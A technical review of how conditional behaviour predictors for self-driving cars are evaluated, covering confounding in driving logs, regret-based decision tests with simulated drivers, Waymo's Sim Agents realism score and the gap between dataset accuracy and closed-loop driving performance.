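In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) introduced the term *conditional behaviour prediction* for forecasting other road users from the history and a complete future trajectory of the ego vehicle. They trained one neural network for both conditional and marginal prediction by giving it the recorded future of one vehicle in 95 per cent of training examples and omitting it in the rest.

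On more than eight million pairs of vehicles, conditioning reduced the average error, weighted by the probability of each mode, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres, or 10 per cent. Tolstaya and colleagues also found a case in which two cars slowed side by side for a traffic light and the model treated one car's braking as informative about the other's. They acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish correlation from causation, and suggest checking whether a plan is likely under the marginal prediction before relying on the predicted response. This check would flag unusual plans, but it would not remove confounding. In the merging example, it would not flag merging, because recorded drivers tried to merge in half of all encounters.

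Conditioning on the whole plan creates a further problem, even if the log records every sign, because the later part of a recorded trajectory depends on how the other driver responded to the earlier part. Suppose ramp drivers start to edge over regardless of any signs, and half of lane drivers yield within a second. The ramp drivers then complete the merge in 95 per cent of cases where the lane driver yielded and 5 per cent where they did not, so the lane driver had yielded in 95 per cent of completed merges. A predictor given the plan "edge over, then complete the merge" therefore predicts yielding with 95 per cent probability, but if an ego vehicle committed to that plan, the other driver would yield only half the time.

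*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) demonstrates this overconfidence in a simulation. Two cars start 15 metres from the point where their paths meet, the human-driven car at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. The robot car plans to accelerate hard and go first. The prediction conditioned on that plan treats the human driver as knowing it in advance, so the human car always yields and the cars never collide. When the researchers made the robot car carry out the plan, the human car sometimes did not yield, and when it did, it started braking much later than predicted.

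Predicting step by step avoids this problem because other road users then respond only to what the ego vehicle has already done. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* does this with a learned driver model that moves every surrounding vehicle a fifth of a second at a time. The ego vehicle can also change its plan partway through the simulation, as it would on the road.

### Better accuracy does not show correct responses

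Conditioning on a plan usually improves open-loop scores, but the scores can improve even if the model has not learned how people respond to the plan. The test uses the recorded plan as input and the recorded response as the right answer. The recorded drivers chose their plans in the same way in the training and test sets, so misleading correlations that the model learns in training also improve its test score.

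The merging example shows how this can favour the wrong model. On the recorded merge attempts, a model that predicts 74 per cent yielding has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.57, and one that predicts 50 per cent has 0.69. An evaluator using this score would choose the first model, although the second is correct for a car that merges regardless of the signs.

Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, measured the effect on real traffic with a predictor that generates the movements of several road users half a second at a time. On Waymo's interactive validation scenes, its soft mAP was 0.395 without the other road user's plan. The score rose by 3.7 per cent when the plan became visible step by step, and by 8.2 per cent when the whole plan was visible from the start. The researchers attribute the better scores with the whole plan largely to predictions that would make no sense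 as reactions. For example, if a self-driving car is stopped behind another car and plans to drive forward, the model may predict that the car in front will move off too, because in recorded traffic the car behind moved in response to the one in front. A self-driving car that acted on this prediction would hit the car in front.

An evaluator can test for this leak from the future. Tang and colleagues split a recorded six-second ego trajectory into three equal parts and calculated how much each improved predictions for the first two seconds. The second and third parts should contribute nothing, because they come after those two seconds. In Trajectron++, a neural predictor, they together reduced the average displacement error by about 60 per cent as much as the first part did. When the researchers blocked the faulty connection, this contribution fell to zero. The minADE stayed at 1.61 metres,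 but the negative log-likelihood worsened from 1.61 to 1.77, so an ordinary comparison would have favoured the faulty version.

A check that takes less work is to give the predictor two plans that are identical for the first two seconds and then diverge. The predictor should assign the same probabilities to the other driver's actions during those two seconds under both plans. Passing either check rules out leakage of future information into the predictions, but not confounding by cues missing from the log.

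Putting the predictor inside a planner does not help test predicted responses to unlogged actions if the evaluator still compares the output with the log. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) generated roughly 10 to 30 candidate plans per scene and predicted how others would respond to each. Conditioning the predictions on the candidate plans brought the chosen plan closer to the human driver's trajectory. However, the log contains the response to only that trajectory, so this result provides little evidence about the accuracy of the predicted responses to the other candidates.

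### Conditioned predictors in 2026

*INTERACT* is a recent planner that takes the step-by-step approach. It selects five candidate plans, called anchors, each a different four-second manoeuvre. Its predictor generates everyone's next half-second of movement, including the ego vehicle's. The system then replaces the ego vehicle's predicted movement with the anchor's and predicts the next half-second from there. The paper calls this exact conditioning, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is closer to an intervention on the model, because the ego vehicle's later movements cannot affect the predictions of others' earlier ones.

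The planner then adjusts each anchor without running the predictor again, which assumes that people respond to the intended manoeuvre rather than its exact path. A penalty keeps the adjusted plan close to its anchor. Without the penalty, the planner made more progress, but two fewer of the 30 lane-change scenarios had a safe time to collision, a drop of 6.7 percentage points. This suggests that the planner was exploiting predicted responses to a plan it no longer followed.

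In closed-loop tests on the 30 interPlan lane changes, *INTERACT* scored 89.07 out of 100. Replacing its conditioned predictions with unconditioned ones reduced the score by 4.36 points, mainly because the car made less progress. On Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios with less emphasis on interaction, the unconditioned version scored 0.14 points higher. The lane-change result is evidence that conditioning helps when other cars react, although the sample is small. The other cars were simulated, and they probably followed a formula for keeping distance rather than responding as human drivers would, because BIBeR's score here matches its score in rule-based traffic.

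Predicting step by step does not remove confounding either. In the merging example, the lane driver responds after the ramp car starts to merge, so the attempt is already in the past when the model predicts the response. A step-by-step predictor trained on that log would still give 74 per cent. Seff and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their model.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that because recordings contain outcomes only for the actions people took, accepting an action as input does not guarantee that a model can correctly predict how the world would respond to an action nobody chose. They want any claim about such responses to include explicit causal assumptions, bounds on its uncertainty and a statement of the situations it covers. Their argument is general and conceptual, with no experiment, but the merging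 example shows that it holds even in a very simple case.

Simulation can show how artificial drivers respond to actions missing from the logs. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) runs each of 606 decision points in the CARLA simulator under 13 ego policies, including braking, accelerating and steering to either side. An evaluator can therefore compare a prediction for any of these policies with what happened in the simulator. *BranchDrive* replays each route from the beginning instead of restoring an exact copy of the scene, so it does not claim to measure exact causal effects. The responses also come from CARLA's traffic, and people might respond differently.

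### Evidence about real drivers

Sometimes the logs contain a *natural experiment*, in which something unrelated to the lane driver changes how often ramp drivers try to merge. Suppose roadworks shorten the ramp for a month, and ramp drivers now try to merge in 90 per cent of encounters with courteous drivers and 60 per cent of encounters with the others. In 1,000 encounters, there are now 750 attempts and 435 yields, compared with 500 and 370 before. The 250 extra attempts led to 65 extra yields, a rate of 26 per cent. If those attempts are typical of the encounters in which ramp drivers used to wait, the evaluator can calculate the correct overall rate, 0.5 × 74 + 0.5 × 26 = 50 per cent, without knowing which drivers were courteous.

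The calculation assumes that the roadworks changed only how often people merged. If lane drivers saw the shortened ramp and became more willing to yield, the result would be too high. The 26 per cent estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is about 7.5 percentage points even with 1,000 encounters before the roadworks and 1,000 during them. Suitable encounters are scarce. Geiger and Straehle's four hours of highway recordings yielded only 23 merges that met their criteria. And a natural experiment covers only the manoeuvres that people happened to make, which may not include the one the planner is considering.

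In a driving simulator with human participants, the experimenter can choose the ego vehicle's action at random. This makes the action independent of the participant's courtesy, so the observed frequency of a response directly estimates its interventional probability. With 200 independent encounters and a true rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Twenty people facing ten merges each would provide less information, because one person's responses tend to be alike. The experimenter can also test merges that are too dangerous to try on a road.

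People in a simulator may yield more or less than they would in traffic, because they can't get hurt or damage their own car and they know that someone is watching. An artificial display or set of controls, like those in Siebinga and colleagues' experiment, can also change how people drive. Simulator results are probably more reliable for comparing manoeuvres, such as whether an earlier merge makes people yield more often, than for estimating how often people yield on a particular highway.

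On-road trials avoid the artificial setting. A test vehicle with a safety driver could choose at random between two acceptable manoeuvres, such as starting to merge now or a second later, and record how the lane driver responds. The analysis has to include merges that the safety driver cancels, because excluding them would leave mostly encounters in which the lane driver looked cooperative and reintroduce the original confounding.

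For safety reasons, researchers running such trials cannot deliberately test the boldest merges on people who never agreed to take part, so the responses that matter most for a collision stay largely unmeasured. Tang and colleagues describe real-world experiments as expensive and dangerous, and note that biased predictions would show up only in the small share of traffic that is highly interactive. The results may also go out of date, because drivers who learn that self-driving cars usually give way may yield to them less often than they did during the trial.

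## Setting up a decision test with simulated drivers

In simulation, a car can attempt even the boldest merges, and an evaluator can rerun an encounter to see how well a different choice would have worked. Geiger and Straehle did not have this comparison because they judged their braking scenario by eye. The comparison requires a measure of how much a wrong model of other drivers worsens the ego vehicle's performance, a task in which the model matters, and simulated drivers for the ego vehicle to interact with.

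### Regret

Let R(a, Y) be the ego vehicle's reward when it carries out plan a and the other driver responds with Y. The value of a plan is its average reward under the driver's true response:

V(a) = average of R(a, Y), with Y drawn from p(Y ∣ H, do(a))

In a simulation, the true response is that of the simulated driver. The planner doesn't know it, so it picks the plan that looks best according to the model, a_model. If a_best is the plan with the highest V, then

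regret = V(a_best) − V(a_model)

Suppose that merging ahead of the lane car scores 10 if its driver yields and −40 if not, and that waiting scores 0. If the driver yields with probability p, the expected score for merging is 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40, so merging beats waiting only when p is above 0.8. The true probability is 0.78, so the expected score for merging is −1.

| Model's yield probability | Prediction error | Value of merging according to the model | Choice | Regret |
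|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | 0.28 | −15 | Wait | 0 |
| **0.82** | 0.04 | 1 | Merge | 1 |

The second model is far more accurate, with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.53, almost the lowest possible, compared with 0.69 for the first. But its small error puts its prediction on the wrong side of the 0.8 threshold, so it loses 1 on average, while the first model's large error causes no loss.

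One scene is not enough to rank the models. In merges where drivers yield 95 per cent of the time, merging is worth 7.5. If the models still predict 0.50 and 0.82, the ego vehicle waits when it uses the first model, for a regret of 7.5, and merges when it uses the second, for a regret of zero. If the two kinds of merge are equally common, the first model's average regret is 3.75 and the second's is 0.5. The evaluator should therefore average regret over a range of scenes, weighted by how often the ego vehicle will meet them.

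Regret can also take many runs to measure. Each merge scores either 10 or −40, so at a yield probability of 0.78 it takes about 3,900 merges to distinguish the expected loss of 1 per merge from zero by three standard errors. Giving every model the same simulated drivers and random numbers helps, because two models that choose the same actions then get identical results.

Real planners add a complication. They consider a limited set of plans and look only a few seconds ahead, so they can choose badly even with perfect predictions. Let a_true be the plan that the same planner chooses when it knows the true response. Regret then splits into two parts:

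regret = [V(a_best) − V(a_true)] + [V(a_true) − V(a_model)]

The first bracket is the planner's share and is never negative. The second is the model's share, which is negative when a wrong prediction offsets a weakness in the planner.

### A task in which predictions change the action

If the lane car is far behind, every reasonable model leads to a merge, so the test cannot distinguish between the models. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) had this problem in an early version of their driving experiment for *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction). A robot car came up behind a human driver and tried to get the driver to move out of the way. Most wrong predictions also had the human leaving the lane, so they led to the right plan, and random predictions would have worked as well as accurate ones. The researchers switched to a merge in which the robot car does well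 only if it anticipates its influence on the human.

A quick way to check whether prediction matters in a task is to run the planner with two extreme models, one that predicts the other driver always yields and one that predicts the other driver never does. If both runs earn about the same reward, better predictions will probably make little difference.

The scenes should also fall on both sides of the threshold, because a test with scenes from only one side would favour a model that always recommends the same action. In the merging example, a wrong choice adds 50 × |p − 0.8| to the expected loss. This loss grows with distance from the threshold, but so does the prediction error needed to change the action.

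### The ego vehicle's reward

If a successful merge gains G and a failed one loses L, merging is worthwhile when the yield probability exceeds L/(G + L). Reducing the loss in the example from 40 to 15 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. At the true probability of 0.78, merging is now worth 4.5. The model that predicts 0.82 leads to the correct decision to merge, while the one that predicts 0.50 leads to waiting, with a regret of 4.5. This reverses the models' ranking, although their predictions haven't changed. If the loss is 90, the threshold is 0.9, and both models lead to the correct decision to wait.

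An evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with several plausible rewards and report the components separately, because two policies with nearly the same overall score can fail in different ways. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained one driving policy purely by *self-play*, in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself. They trained a second in the same way but also kept it close to a model of 30 minutes of recorded human driving. In replayed traffic, the first policy reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in 96.7 per cent of drives, and the second did so in 96.8 per cent. But the first caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of drives, compared with 0.7 per cent for the second, and the second left the road more often.

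The collisions that the pure self-play policy caused were also more severe. Of these, 23 per cent changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2 per cent of those caused by a policy trained with human data. A reward that gives every collision the same penalty does not reflect this difference.

Leaving something out of the reward can have side effects too. In training, Cornelisse and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and nothing else. Because later rewards counted for less, the pure self-play policy rushed to the goal, taking 38 time steps on average, while the policy trained with human data took 64.

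### The planner and the baselines

The test should use the same planner, candidate plans and replanning rate for every model, and the planner has to use the output under test. A planner that acts only on the most probable mode will merge whenever the yield probability is above 0.5, so it treats 0.55 and 0.95 alike. The planning horizon also has to be long enough, because a planner with a three-second horizon will not account for a collision that a failed merge would cause after four seconds.

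Running the planner with the true response gives a_true, which separates the regret due to the planner from the regret due to the model. Fixed policies are equally important as baselines. Suppose the test contains equal numbers of merges with yield probabilities of 0.6, 0.78 and 0.95. With the original rewards, a car that always waits has an average regret of 2.5, and one that always merges has 3.67. A model that predicts the average probability of 0.78 for every scene also makes the planner wait every time. The evaluator can credit a learned model with usefully telling the scenes apart only if its average regret is below 2.5.

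### Log replay

The remaining choice is how to control the other cars. The simplest option is log replay, in which a lane driver who slowed to let someone in will slow again even if the ego vehicle stays back, and one who kept going will never yield.

Log replay can make a test too hard or too easy. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) warns that it greatly overstates how aggressive people are. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) points out that a car trained in such traffic can learn to wait for a guaranteed gap instead of negotiating one. The most accurate prediction in replayed traffic ignores the ego vehicle's plan, so a model that correctly predicts how people respond to that plan gains no advantage and may do worse.

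Collision counts can also mislead, because replayed cars sometimes hit the ego vehicle from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore separately count the collisions that the ego vehicle caused. That count still includes some collisions that the ego vehicle had almost no way to avoid. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, their policies' at-fault collision rate rose from 0.7 per cent to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent, partly because some replayed cars cut in very abruptly.

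Yadav and Meisen trained their model among reactive cars but tested it in log replay, so that errors in the simulated drivers would not affect its score. Log replay is reasonable for testing whether a car recovers from its own drift, but poor for testing a contested merge, where the outcome depends on how the other driver reacts.

### Rule-based drivers

The most common reactive alternative is the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead:

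acceleration = A [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(AB))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The other parameters are the maximum acceleration A, comfortable braking B, the minimum gap s₀ and the preferred time gap T.

Suppose the lane car travels at 20 metres per second and has a desired speed of 25, with A = 1, s₀ = 2 and T = 1.5. While the ego vehicle is beside it on the ramp, the lane car has no vehicle ahead and accelerates at 0.6 metres per second squared. If the ego vehicle moves in 12 metres ahead at the same speed, s* is 32 and the formula gives a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared, which is emergency braking. The lane car brakes like this every time because the formula doesn't include a choice about whether to let another vehicle in, so a test with such drivers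 rewards an ego vehicle for forcing its way in.

An IDM driver accommodates anyone directly ahead but ignores anyone approaching from the side. This may explain why Montali and colleagues call the IDM overly accommodating, while *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) says that IDM cars are often uncooperative at junctions.

Peng and colleagues used a neural network instead of IDM to control the cars nearest to the ego vehicle or otherwise most likely to interact with it, and left the rest on log replay. On difficult nuPlan scenarios with the same ego planner, IDM cars never left the road and rarely hit each other, but the ego vehicle's collision rate was 2.33 per cent with them, compared with 1.45 per cent with the learned drivers and 1.53 per cent under log replay. The learned drivers also reproduced the recorded distribution of times to collision much more closely than the IDM cars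 did.

The choice of simulated drivers can change how planners compare. *BIBeR*, the game-based planner of Distelzweig and colleagues, clearly beat its non-game counterpart only among learned drivers. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained by imitation score between 85 and 90 in replayed nuPlan traffic but struggle to adapt to IDM traffic. An evaluator who uses only one kind of simulated driver cannot tell whether a result depends on that choice.

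### Drivers with known utilities and learned drivers

The evaluator can also write a utility function for the simulated driver and compute the driver's best response to any plan. The evaluator can then calculate regret accurately and change one trait at a time, such as how far ahead the driver looks. However, nobody knows the utility functions of real drivers, so the simulated driver may not be realistic. The results show how a model would perform if people drove as specified, so the evaluator should repeat the test with several utility functions.

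Learned drivers imitate recorded traffic and can reproduce much of its variety, but they do not always react to the ego vehicle. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, gave each simulated car its recorded final position as a goal. The cars largely retraced their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did, so the simulator was in effect replaying the log. An evaluator can check for this by running the same scene with two ego plans, such as merging and hanging back, to see whether the car in the lane responds differently.

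Learned drivers may also crash too often. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) tested its simulated drivers on nuPlan with an independent planner controlling the ego vehicle. The rate of collisions between the ego vehicle and other cars was 10.5 per cent with a rule-based planner and 13.1 per cent with a learned one. The rates for Nexus, an earlier simulator, were 34.5 and 38.3 per cent. Some of these collisions may be the planners' fault, but a test with rates this high could not detect a drop in the ego vehicle's collision rate from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent.

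Some learned drivers have adjustable styles, which would let an evaluator check whether a result holds for more cautious or slower drivers. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, built drivers with separate settings for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. In an early version, 76 per cent of the road users adjusted for lower speed had stalled, which made the setting seem to work extremely well. In the final version, drivers on that setting kept 95 per cent of the recorded speed.

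### How Waymo scores realism

The main public test of learned drivers is Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge. Entrants receive a map and one second of history, and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for all the road users present, in steps of a tenth of a second. Waymo requires one model for the ego vehicle and a separate one for the rest of the traffic, so that the traffic model could, in principle, work with new ego software. At each step, both models may use only what has already happened.

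Each scene has only one recorded future, so the evaluator cannot compare it directly with the full range of things that drivers might have done. The score instead measures how probable the recording is according to the 32 simulations. The current version dates from 2025 and uses ten features:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning rate and change in turning rate
- **Interaction:** collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision
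- **Map:** leaving the road, distance to the road edge and running a red light

For each feature j, the evaluator builds a histogram of the simulated values. Let hⱼ(xₜ) be the share of them in the same bin as the recorded value xₜ. The feature's score and the overall realism score are

mⱼ = exp[(1/T) Σₜ log hⱼ(xₜ)]  and  realism = Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1, and the evaluator averages the result over all scenes. If the lane car avoids a collision in the recording and in 24 of the 32 simulations, its collision score is about 0.75.

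Montali and colleagues explain that the score treats values at different moments as interchangeable, so a simulated driver doesn't lose points for braking slightly earlier than the real one. As a result, even 32 exact copies of the recording score below 1, because when a car changes speed, its values fall into several bins. The table gives results from Lu and colleagues and from Pourkeshavarz and colleagues under the 2025 version of the score.

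| Simulated drivers | Realism score |
|---|---|
| **Constant velocity** | 0.3985 |
| **Adjustable drivers of Lu and colleagues** | 0.7145 |
| **TrajTok** | 0.7852 |
| **SMART-R1** | 0.7855 |
| **AutoWorld** | 0.7865 |
| **Copies of the recording** | 0.8330 |

In the comparison by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, six of the leading methods score within 0.002 of each other. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives SUMO, a rule-based simulator, a score of 0.653 under the 2024 version of the metric. That score is not directly comparable with those in the table because Waymo changes the metric's features and weights each year, as *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes.

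For a decision test, the biggest gap is that entrants also supply the ego vehicle's driver, which Waymo scores on how well it imitates the log. A simulated lane driver could therefore score well and still respond wrongly to an ego vehicle that merges more boldly than anyone in the log. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that testing the traffic with independent ego planners would be valuable. The official score also covers only selected road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) supplements it by checking all moving road users for collisions, traffic violations and leaving the road.

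Errors in the recordings also affect the score. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which measurement noise makes a human-driven car appear to hit the road edge, so simulated drivers lose points for staying clear of the edge. A manual review found such cases in about 6 per cent of validation scenes. The paper says Waymo planned to revise the scoring for 2025.

A model can score high on realism and still drive unsafely. When Cornelisse and colleagues computed the realism score for their own policies, the one trained with 30 minutes of human data got 0.725. SMART, a model trained to imitate 52 days of driving, got 0.755 but caused more than twice as many collisions in replayed traffic. The aim is not to make simulated drivers as safe as possible, because real traffic includes distracted people. Montali and colleagues caution that methods designed to remove collisions may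 also remove this distracted behavior.

A good predictor also doesn't automatically make a good simulated driver. Wayformer was the most accurate predictor in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, and Montali and colleagues used it as a simulated driver by having each car follow its most probable prediction. Under the 2023 version, it scored 0.575 with a new prediction every half second but only 0.338 with one every tenth of a second, not far above the 0.287 for constant velocity. A predictor trained only on recorded histories can go wrong when it has to continue from its own earlier output.

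### Testing a model against drivers trained on the same logs

If the simulated drivers and the model under test learn from the same logs, they can share mistakes. In the earlier confounding example, a simulated driver trained on the log would yield to 74 per cent of merges, and a model trained on the same log would predict that rate. The true rate for a car that always merges is 50 per cent. An ego vehicle using this model would merge and have no regret in the simulation, but on the road it would lose 0.5 on average. An ego vehicle using a model that correctly predicted 50 per cent would wait, and its regret in the simulation would be 0.7.

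A policy can also adapt to the drivers it trains with. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies in replayed traffic. When tested there, these policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of drives, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 per cent for the best policies trained by self-play with human data. When each policy drove among copies of itself, the replay-trained policies had a collision rate of 0.8 to 1.2 per cent, compared with about 0.2 per cent for the self-play policies.

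Training the simulated drivers on different logs, with a different kind of model, reduces the overlap. It would not remove the confounding, because ramp drivers in other cities also choose when to merge. The evaluator should therefore include some simulated drivers designed to respond differently from the drivers in the logs. Comparing their responses with those of people in a randomised driving-simulator experiment would help show which of these simulated drivers are plausible.

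### A merge that depends on influencing the other driver

Swamy and colleagues used simulated drivers with known utilities to compare how a robot car drives when it relies on different kinds of model. The robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with a simulated human behind it in the middle or left lane. Trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the robot car has to move left. It gets the highest reward by merging in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If it lets the human pass first, it makes less progress.

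The simulated human plans five time steps ahead and cares about distance from the robot car, distance from the lane edges, progress, smooth control and staying on the road. The human also knows the robot car's plan u_R and responds with the best plan of their own:

u_H(u_R) = the plan u_H that maximises R_H(u_H, u_R; θ)

where θ contains the weights of the human's utility. The robot car has a similar reward, with an added penalty for hitting the trucks. It chooses the plan that earns the most given the predicted human response, carries out the first action and plans again. The researchers compared five learners.

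| Learner | What it learns | Source of data |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory of mind** | The weights θ of the human's utility | Human reactions to a robot car at constant speed |
| **Black box, off-policy** | A neural network that predicts the human's actions | The same reactions |
| **Black box, on-policy** | The same kind of network | Drives planned with its own latest predictions |
| **Black box, idealised exploration** | The same kind of network | On-policy drives, plus drives planned with the true human response |
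| **Model-free** | The robot car's actions, with no model of the human | Its own trial and error |

In psychology, "theory of mind" means assumptions about how someone else makes decisions. Here it means a utility-based model with exactly the right features and the right account of how the human plans. The researchers first trained this model and the black-box models on a human driving alone. They measured the reward earned in test scenes, which ranks the learners in the same order as regret would.

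With the utility-based model, the robot car merged in front of the human even before the model had been trained on any interaction data, and the model improved with data. The car kept letting the human pass when it used the off-policy black-box model. That model's training data showed only mild reactions to a car at constant speed, and the model did not extrapolate from them to the stronger reaction that the merge required.

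Collecting data on-policy did not help either. The black-box model initially predicted that the human would not react, so the robot car never tried to merge ahead. The new data therefore contained no examples of a human making room, and the prediction never changed. Idealised exploration broke this cycle by supplying those examples, but a real robot car could not collect them this way without already knowing how the human would respond. According to the paper, the black-box model trained with idealised exploration matched the utility-based model's performance with about ten times as much data, but on average it still waited for the human to pass, so the match may not have been complete. The model-free learner needed several orders of magnitude more data and never came close to the same performance.

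Part of the utility-based model's early advantage came from its initial settings. Data from a human driving alone provides no information about how strongly people avoid other cars, but the model still had a nonzero weight on avoidance after this training. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that if the initial setting had been different and the later data had shown no influence from the robot car, the utility-based model would have done no better than the off-policy and on-policy black-box models.

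### Simulated humans who break the model's assumptions

The first comparison favoured the utility-based model because the simulated human matched its assumptions exactly. The researchers then changed the human in eight ways.

| Simulated human | Change |
|---|---|
| **Obstructed view** | Cannot see cars in blind spots |
| **Lane prediction** | Swerves out of the lane when the robot car angles slightly towards it |
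| **Myopic** | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| **Non-isotropic distance** | Minds cars alongside less than cars in the same lane |
| **Bounded controls** | Can accelerate and turn only half as hard |
| **Blind-spot protective** | Dislikes having a car in a blind spot |
| **Panicking** | Has the same reduced controls and stops if a car is close behind |
| **Aggressive** | Tries to stay in front of the robot car |

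This test left out the model-free learner. Where possible, the black-box model learned from drives planned with the modified human's true response. The utility-based model still did better at first with every human. With more data, the black-box model caught up in most cases but never overtook it.

The utility-based model sometimes succeeded because its prediction was wrong. It predicted that the aggressive human would slow down more than they did. The planner optimized over only a short period, and the false prediction made merging in front look like the best choice over that period. Merging did earn a higher reward over the whole drive, but with such a short horizon, the planner would not have chosen it if the prediction had been accurate.

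An invented example shows how splitting the regret would reveal this. Suppose that, compared with waiting, merging ahead of the aggressive human earns 1 less over the planner's horizon but 3 more over the whole drive. The planner waits when given the true response, for a regret of 3, but merges when given the false prediction, for a regret of 0. The planner's share of the regret is therefore 3 and the model's is −3. An evaluator who saw only the total of zero would credit the model with understanding aggressive drivers. Repeating the test with a longer planning horizon would show whether the advantage lasts. The result also depends on the reward, since a heavier penalty for close passes could make the same merge a bad choice.

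The researchers tested transfer by pairing models trained on the original human with the modified humans. Both kinds of model transferred better when the change was small, and both kept their performance with the lane-prediction and blind-spot-protective humans. The utility-based model did better than the black-box model with the aggressive human and the one with an obstructed view. It also did better with the myopic, panicking and bounded-controls humans, who drove more slowly and so made merging in front even more rewarding. The black-box model predicted poorly in these unfamiliar situations. Some of the utility-based model's advantage therefore came from a tendency to merge ahead, which happened to suit slower drivers.

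Swamy and colleagues caution that they studied only one task, one form of utility-based model and hypothetical human behaviour. In another task, the model's errors might worsen the effects of a short horizon instead of offsetting them. They expect black-box models to usually outperform utility-based ones given enough of the right data. They also suggest that better exploration, or recordings of people merging in front of each other, could make the on-policy version work without idealised data.

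## What happens when predictors are connected to planners

Swamy and colleagues used a single merge and an artificial driver whose utility they wrote themselves. Other researchers have connected published predictors to complete planners and compared the predictors' accuracy on recorded data with how well the planners then drove.

### Accuracy on a dataset and accuracy during the drive

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic comparison of this kind in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* They tested eight predictors in SUMMIT, a simulator in which other road users react to the ego vehicle. One predictor assumed constant velocity, one assumed constant acceleration, two looked up similar past trajectories, and four were neural networks. In each experiment, the ego vehicle drove 50 scenarios with each predictor, following a 50-metre path through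 randomly placed cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

The researchers trained the predictors on 59,944 scenarios from the same simulator used for the drives, so the other road users followed the same rules in both. This rules out one common reason for a mismatch between the dataset and the drives.

Tran and colleagues used two planners, which controlled only the ego vehicle's speed; a separate controller steered it along the path. *RVO* treats each prediction as certain, avoids the predicted positions and starts afresh at every step. *DESPOT* samples many possible futures and allows for uncertainty and other people's reactions. The driving score averaged three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: how rarely the ego vehicle came within a metre of someone, its average speed, and the smoothness of its ride. Tran and colleagues counted near-contacts because DESPOT rarely caused collisions.

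Average displacement error on the dataset did not predict the driving score. With RVO there was no relationship, and with DESPOT the less accurate predictors tended to produce better driving, although that trend was not statistically significant. *Dynamic* error, the same measure calculated during the drives by comparing each forecast with what the simulated road users did next, tracked the driving score much more closely with both planners.

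### The dynamics gap

Tran and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to what they call the *dynamics gap*. In a dataset, the ego vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the predictor outputs. When a planner drives the vehicle, it uses the predictions to choose the next position, and other road users respond to where the vehicle has gone.

Suppose the recording shows the ramp car hanging back while the lane car holds its speed. One predictor forecasts this correctly, and another forecasts that the lane driver will slow down. After three seconds, the second forecast is 9 metres off the recorded position. In the simulator, an ego vehicle using the second predictor starts to merge, and the lane driver may then slow down much as predicted. In that case the forecast is right, because the ego vehicle's merge changed what the lane driver did. If the lane driver doesn't slow down, the same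 forecast leads to hard braking. The 9-metre error was calculated from the recording, so it doesn't measure what happens in either simulated drive.

The researchers measured the gap by how much it changed the correlation between prediction error and driving score. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with a higher driving score. The table gives their figures for each planner. The two correlations are calculated from the other rows.

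| | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance from a perfect correlation, using dataset error** | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| **Change when using dynamic error** | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| **Share attributed to the dynamics gap** | 77.0% | 70.3% |
| **Implied correlation, dataset error** | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| **Implied correlation, dynamic error** | −0.77 | −0.51 |

These percentages are not shares of a whole. Tran and colleagues calculated the effect of three other factors in the same way, and for RVO the four changes add up to 1.42, more than the total of 1.00. Switching from ADE to minADE on the fixed dataset moved RVO's correlation by 0.70, nearly as much as measuring error during the drive did. The same switch moved DESPOT's correlation by 0.45, which left it positive. With only eight predictors, a correlation of −0.77 is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but one of −0.51 is not.

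The dynamic error and the driving score also come from the same drives, so either could affect the other. If the ego vehicle brakes abruptly, people nearby may swerve, which makes the forecasts look worse and lowers the driving score even if the predictor did not cause the braking. The dataset contained only selected stretches of the simulated scenarios, so a difference in scenes may explain part of the change. A cleaner test would record the drives made with each predictor and score all eight predictors on every set of recordings. If the ranking depended on which predictor was used in the recorded drives, the dynamics gap would be the likely reason.

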